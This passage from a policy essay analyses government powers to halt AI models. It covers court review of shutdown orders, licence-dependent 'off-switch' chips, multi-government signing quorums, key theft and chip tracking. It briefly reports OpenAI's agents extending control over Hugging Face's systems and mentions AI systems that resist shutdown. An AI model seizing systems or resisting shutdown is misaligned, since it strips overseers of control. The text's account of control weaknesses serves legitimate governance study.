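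Critics also fear that officials will use the power to punish companies they dislike. CEPA notes that the June order came within 24 hours of a corporate complaint and targeted a company already in litigation with the administration over another dispute. Unnamed sources told Axios that Anthropic's poor communication with the administration had contributed to the order. One source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company had not done well at appreciating their ideological differences, and a source described the same way suggested that a change of attitude might be enough to fix the problem. This does not prove that the order was a pretext, but it is a reason to require the official who gives such an order to write down the evidence. Someone familiar with the June order expected companies to avoid crossing the White House in future, so the power could affect their behaviour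 even if officials never used it again.

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) treats the switch itself as the danger. A mandatory shutdown function does give a thief or a hostile insider something new to attack. But large developers can already cut off users, as Anthropic did within five hours, so H.R. 9917 would mostly require them to keep that ability. The added risk would be greater if officials had a direct connection to the switch, but the bill does not give them one.

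Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed going further than the bill. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Blocking training avoids some of the difficulties of a stop, since no customers depend on the model yet. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry has gained control of its regulator, for instance to burden smaller rivals with rules that only large companies can afford. The objection has some force when a leading company helps design the rules. It is weaker against H.R. 9917, because the bill's thresholds exempt small developers and Anthropic's experience in June suggests that the company does not control its regulator.

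### A judge before the order or after it

To let courts check a government's power to stop an AI model, the law could require officials to get a judge's approval before giving an order, as police often must for a search, or let them act first and defend the order in court afterwards. Waiting for approval delays a stop even when it is justified, but if the court reviews the order only afterwards, an unjustified stop stays in force until the court rules.

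Suppose that a fraction p of the orders officials seek are justified, that advance approval takes c hours and that later review takes r hours. Each hour of delay in a justified stop does harm h, and each hour of a wrongful stop does harm w. If the court always decides correctly, advance approval costs p × h × c on average and later review costs (1 − p) × w × r. Advance approval is therefore better when

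h/w < ((1 − p)/p) × (r/c).

In an invented example, four in five orders are justified, advance approval takes ten hours and later review takes a week. Advance approval is then better only if an hour of real danger does less than 4.2 times the harm of an hour of wrongful stoppage. This limit rises to 16.8 if only half of the orders are justified. If four in five are justified but the court can finish its later review in one day, the limit falls to 0.6, so acting first is better even when the danger does somewhat less harm per hour than the stoppage. Much of the case for letting officials act first therefore depends on how quickly a court can correct them.

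A ten-hour court hearing would have caused less delay in the first of the two emergencies of 2026 than in the second. In June, nearly a day passed between Amazon's first call and the letter. If officials had gone to a judge early on Friday, the hearing would have ended at about the time the letter arrived. They would have had to put their evidence in writing, and Anthropic could have shown the judge what older models did with the same prompts. In July, a hearing of that length would have used up most of the 13 hours in which OpenAI's agents extended their control over Hugging Face's systems.

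Advance approval is also imperfect protection against abuse. In an emergency, the judge may hear only from the government, on secret evidence that neither the judge nor the company can test. Judges often defer to officials on national security, so they would approve some orders based on pretexts. Later review allows a fuller hearing, but only if somebody asks for one. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and access returned without a court judgment. A company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may decide not to sue even if it has a good case.

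A sensible compromise would let officials order a stop at once but make the order lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a court extended it. A court hearing would happen automatically, whether or not the company was willing to sue, and affected customers could give evidence. Perez proposes a similar rule, with written reasons, a short time limit, renewal only on fresh evidence, and named conditions for restarting. Under such a rule, an order like the one in June would have lasted three days unless the government persuaded a judge to extend it.

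The time limit creates a risk, because the order could expire before a slow court rules, letting a dangerous system restart. The judge should therefore be able to grant a brief extension before reaching a full decision, at least where the system has already resisted a shutdown. Officials should also need the court's permission to issue a second order on the same facts, or they could renew the first one indefinitely. Waiting a few days to block a training run rarely puts anyone in danger, so a judge could usually hear both sides first.

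## Chips that need renewed permission from several parties

A judge or an official can order a company to stop a model, but the order has no effect on chips that nobody can find. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Several researchers have proposed AI chips that stop working unless an outside party keeps renewing their permission to run. If each renewal needed signatures from several governments, those governments would share the power to stop the chips wherever they were.

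### How the allowance works

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out a detailed design. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block performs a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and does so only while it has an allowance. The allowance works like credit on a prepaid phone:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero.
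2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner would probably pass on to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature. If it is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one.
6. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the work, and the chip's calculations fail.

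The authoriser signs with a secret key. The block contains only the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one, so an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret to steal. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.

Permission has to expire because an "off" signal may never reach a hidden chip. Its owner can shield the building and disconnect the chip from the internet. Under Petrie's design, isolating the chip also cuts it off from new licences, so it stops when its current licence runs out. A spacecraft's command-loss timer also acts when no commands arrive, but it tries to restore contact, while a security block only stops the chip.

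Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100 chip. To use a stolen chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the work they do. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret, non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. A government with its own chip engineers would be harder to stop.

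The design is only a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and classes embedded off-switches as plausible but lacking working prototypes. It cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough.

A simpler version, called *offline licensing*, could arrive sooner. It counts a chip's operations in firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) expect that it would need less than a year of research and could reach existing chips through an update. They cite as a commercial precedent Intel's "On Demand" service, which remotely activates features of processors that customers already own. But they rate the firmware version's resistance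 to tampering as low.

### How long a licence should last

Suppose a licence allows as many operations as a chip can perform in three days at full speed. If the authoriser decides to refuse further licences just after a renewal, the chip can still run for three days at full speed, six at half speed, or thirty at a tenth of full speed. The total amount of work is the same in each case, so running slowly would not help someone train a larger model. It could help an AI agent that needs time more than computing power, for example to wait for a bank transfer.

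Now suppose that nobody refuses, but the connection to the authoriser fails. A lawful user running chips at full use would have to stop within three days, and much sooner if the allowance was nearly used up when the connection failed. A careful user would renew early. Always keeping at least two days' allowance would get that user through any two-day outage, but a refusal would then take at least two days to stop the user's chips.

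No licence length solves both problems. Let A be the number of days of full-speed work left when the last licence arrives, and u the fraction of full speed at which the chip runs. The chip stops after

A/u

days. The block cannot distinguish a refusal from a broken cable, so A/u is both the latency of a stop and the longest outage the chip can survive. For refusals to take effect within S days, A/u must be no more than S. For chips to survive an outage of D days, it must be at least D. Both are possible only if D is no greater than S.

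One-hour licences could have stopped OpenAI's agents partway through their attack on Hugging Face if someone had noticed it, but they would also stop lawful users' chips whenever the connection failed for an hour. Thirty-day licences would keep chips running through almost any outage, but would also let a dangerous system run for a month.

Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with emergency channels such as satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices. A spare channel shortens outages without giving more time to a chip that has been refused renewal. It would have to be independent of the main channel, since two cables in the same trench can fail together.

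Two details of the design change this calculation. First, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so if a storm cut both electricity and communications, a lawful user would have no margin once the power returned. But officials who cut a data centre's power would not have to keep it off, because the chips would need new licences to restart. Second, the allowance adds up, so an owner who obtained ten three-day licences in advance could run for thirty days. To prevent this, authorisers would have to refuse early requests or designers would have to cap the allowance.

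A sudden halt could also interrupt work that people depend on. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a licence slows to 1% of its normal performance. Users could then save their work and shut down in an orderly way. But 100,000 chips at 1% still have the computing power of 1,000 chips at full speed, so the scheme would restrict a large data centre less than a small one.

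### Five signers

Petrie recommends a quorum to protect against theft of the authoriser's key, but leaves licensing by several independent parties to future work. Ansari gives shared cryptographic control of training runs the lowest of four feasibility ratings, "speculative", because nobody has built a prototype. Unsolved problems include how to choose the signers and what to do when one does not respond.

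Suppose five governments each hold a key. The table shows how many refusals would stop the chips, using the formula for any system that needs k of n consents to run. The last column assumes, for illustration, that each government independently misses one renewal in 100 because of a dispute, a holiday or a technical fault.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Colluding signers or stolen keys that keep them running | Renewals that fail by accident |
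|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 in 20 |

Three-day licences need about 122 renewals a year. If all five governments had to sign, the chips would stop by accident about six times a year. If only three of the five had to sign, they would stop by accident about once in 800 years, although that figure is much too optimistic if one war or one network fault can prevent three governments from signing at once.

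After a halt under the five-of-five rule, the chips restart only when the last government signs, so any one government could keep every chip off for as long as it liked.

### Rival states

Suppose two of the five governments are rival great powers and the other three are smaller states. If three signatures are enough, a great power that wins over two smaller states can keep its own chips running even if its rival objects. The same three can refuse to sign for the rival's chips, since each licence covers only one block's random number. The smaller states would face heavy pressure from both sides, through trade, loans or threats. The signature of a smaller state that depends on a great power for its defence is hardly independent.

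If all five must sign, a great power gains nothing by coercing one or two of the others to sign, because it needs all four. But it can halt its rival's chips by refusing to sign, and so can the smallest member. A government could withhold its signature to demand something unrelated, such as an end to sanctions, and it would have the most leverage just before the others' licences expired.

A rule with two groups would avoid some of this. Each great power would form a group with two of its allies, and a licence would need signatures from two of the three states in each group. Neither group could license its own chips alone, and no single state could block a licence. With the same invented figures, about one renewal in 1,700 would fail by accident, or roughly one every 14 years if each licence lasted three days.

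Either group could still cut off only the other's chips. To prevent that, the governments could sign a single list of the random numbers from all their chips, so that a licence would be valid for everyone or for no one. A government that halted its rival's chips would then also halt its own. But the signers could no longer stop one dangerous data centre unless they first agreed to leave its chips off the list.

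Neither great power is likely to put its military chips under such a rule, because its rival could then switch them off in a war. The arrangement is more plausible for large commercial data centres, where a halt would be expensive but would not leave a country undefended.

### Lost keys and emergency renewals

A thief who steals enough keys can sign unlimited licences. In Petrie's design, the public keys are part of the circuit, so nobody can change them in chips already sold. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft. If enough keys are destroyed, the chips stop permanently. Backups in several countries reduce that risk, but each one is another copy that someone could steal.

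The governments could also hold shares of a single key, with any three shares enough to sign. If one share were stolen, they could issue new shares without changing the chips, and the stolen share would become useless as long as the other holders destroyed their old ones. The same method could remove a government that leaves the agreement. The method fails if three holders secretly keep their old shares.

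An emergency licence could help when war or an earthquake makes some signers unreachable. For example, two of the five governments could be allowed to sign a one-day licence. If they could repeat this without limit, they could keep the chips running indefinitely, and the real quorum would be two. A limit of three such licences a year would give lawful users three extra days during an outage, but it would also let two governments delay a justified halt by three days.

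The chip would have to store the number of emergency licences it had used even when powered off, or its owner could reset the count by switching the chip off. Petrie's main security block does not keep such a record, but one variant permanently alters a tiny part of its memory each time it accepts a licence. Designers could use that variant to count emergency licences.

### Proposals for who should hold the keys

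*Resourced Authority* (2026), a design for licensing AI agents through hardware, gives governing authority to whoever holds the key that signs the licences. It also requires that a running agent never need to contact the people who govern it, so a licence must be on the chip before work starts. The keyholder decides what runs next but cannot interrupt work already licensed.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build the ability to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. This "Off Switch" would include laws and institutions as well as technology. Their open questions include who should control it, what the chain of command would be, how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer dangers, and how to prevent an illegitimate seizure of power. They also ask how to secure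 it against hackers and against a misaligned AI that shuts down other AI systems.

They name the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as examples of a legitimate authority. A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. A single permanent member could therefore keep the chips running if a halt required a resolution, or stop them if each renewal required one. Any seven members could also block a renewal by withholding their votes.

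Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a plan for four institutions that includes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would place restrictions on exporting the most advanced chips to states that had not met an international agency's safeguards. According to Ansari, Belfield also describes a system in which every party must approve a large training run before it begins, so any one of them could block it.

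*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which Petrie co-wrote, proposes a second processor that sits with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and enforces rules on its use. Different parties could set the rules, from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states". Ansari considers one enclosure easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but notes that it creates a single point of failure.

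Al Ramiah and colleagues would give a national regulator or a treaty body the power to issue licences. The authority could approve them automatically in normal conditions and refuse them if, for example, someone moved a chip to a prohibited country. Automatic approval would save work, but it could defeat the purpose of an expiring permission. If a computer signs every request unless a majority of governments objects, the chips keep running while the governments argue. To prevent this, each government's computer would have to stop signing unless that government regularly renewed its consent, perhaps once a week.

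### Objections and replies

The strongest political objection is that one state could control everyone's chips. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that gives a single authority that much power over them. Ukraine's dependence on Starlink shows why a customer might worry even about a friendly supplier. Barnett and Scher reply that an Off Switch built by many countries, with equal obligations for all, carries less risk of authoritarian control than other ways of achieving a global halt. They mainly compare it with one country gaining such a lead in AI that it can impose a halt on the rest. That is a low standard, and equal obligations would not prevent three of five key holders from acting together against the other two.

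In August 2025 Nvidia argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because these would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Petrie's design avoids part of this problem. Its workings need not be secret, and it has no "off" command for a hacker to send. But a hacker could block licences or attack the authorisers, and a fault in the blocks could halt lawful users. One successful attack on the authorisers could affect hospitals and banks in many countries, which no attack on a single data centre could do.

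Buyers would also have to trust the manufacturer. Petrie proposes that inspectors take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with the approved design. If a manufacturer had altered 1% of its chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. The inspectors would still have to recognise the change among billions of transistors. Each renewal also sends about ten kilobytes of data out of the chip, which may worry operators who keep their data centres offline.

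*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of hardware and policy researchers, warns that governments could use controls of this kind for surveillance. A licence request need not reveal what a chip is computing, but authorisers could demand this information before they sign. The treaty would have to limit what information they may demand.

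Existing chips are a harder problem. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. If every new chip had security blocks from a certain date, and no old chips failed or were retired, the old ones would provide half of total computing power after ten months and less than 4% after four years. But there would still be just as many of them, and more efficient software could make them more dangerous. The mechanism would therefore be better at limiting the largest future projects than at stopping someone with a warehouse of old chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accepts that governments would have to manage these stocks separately.

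A licence also offers little protection when the danger comes from a lawful data centre. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) points out that most hardware proposals guard against people who should not have the chips, rather than against an advanced model that misbehaves on its own developer's machines. The authorisers would keep renewing the developer's licences until someone told them of the problem. The paper says shutting down the whole chip is too drastic because it would disrupt other work on the same system, and proposes slowing the chip gradually instead.

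In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip, including tracking and remote shutdown, TechInformed reports, though no one had shown that built-in switches existed. A Chinese company might accept a chip that needed Beijing's signature as well as Washington's, but it would want proof that Washington could not stop the chip alone. It might also prefer a Chinese chip with no such mechanism. Ansari warns that controls of this kind depend on a few manufacturers dominating production, and that this dominance may end before the controls are ready.

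O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if officials could locate and deactivate diverted chips, governments would have less reason to extend export bans to countries through which smugglers operate. Chip makers might then be able to keep selling there.

### What the law and the industry require

The United States is considering a much weaker measure. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to detect chip smuggling, and Export Compliance Daily notes that it would not require kill switches. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that this version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require that exported advanced chips have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. The department could choose periodic inspections or software that reports a chip's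 location. Rehman objects that owners can move incriminating equipment off site before auditors arrive unless inspections are random or come at very short notice. In November, negotiators were considering including the bill in the annual defence act.

The simplest location check uses the speed of light. A server sends a chip a challenge and times the reply. If the reply takes ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

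The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that they could do it, according to Foster. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia had already built an optional software update that could estimate which country a chip was in (The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*).

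CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced tighter export safeguards on 30 November 2026, days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing. Nvidia will make tracking compulsory for certain foreign customers, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026).

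Tracking shows officials where a chip is but does not let them shut it down. If a smuggler disconnects a tracked chip, it stops sending its location, and officials may open an investigation, but the chip keeps working. Under Petrie's design, the chip would stop working within days.
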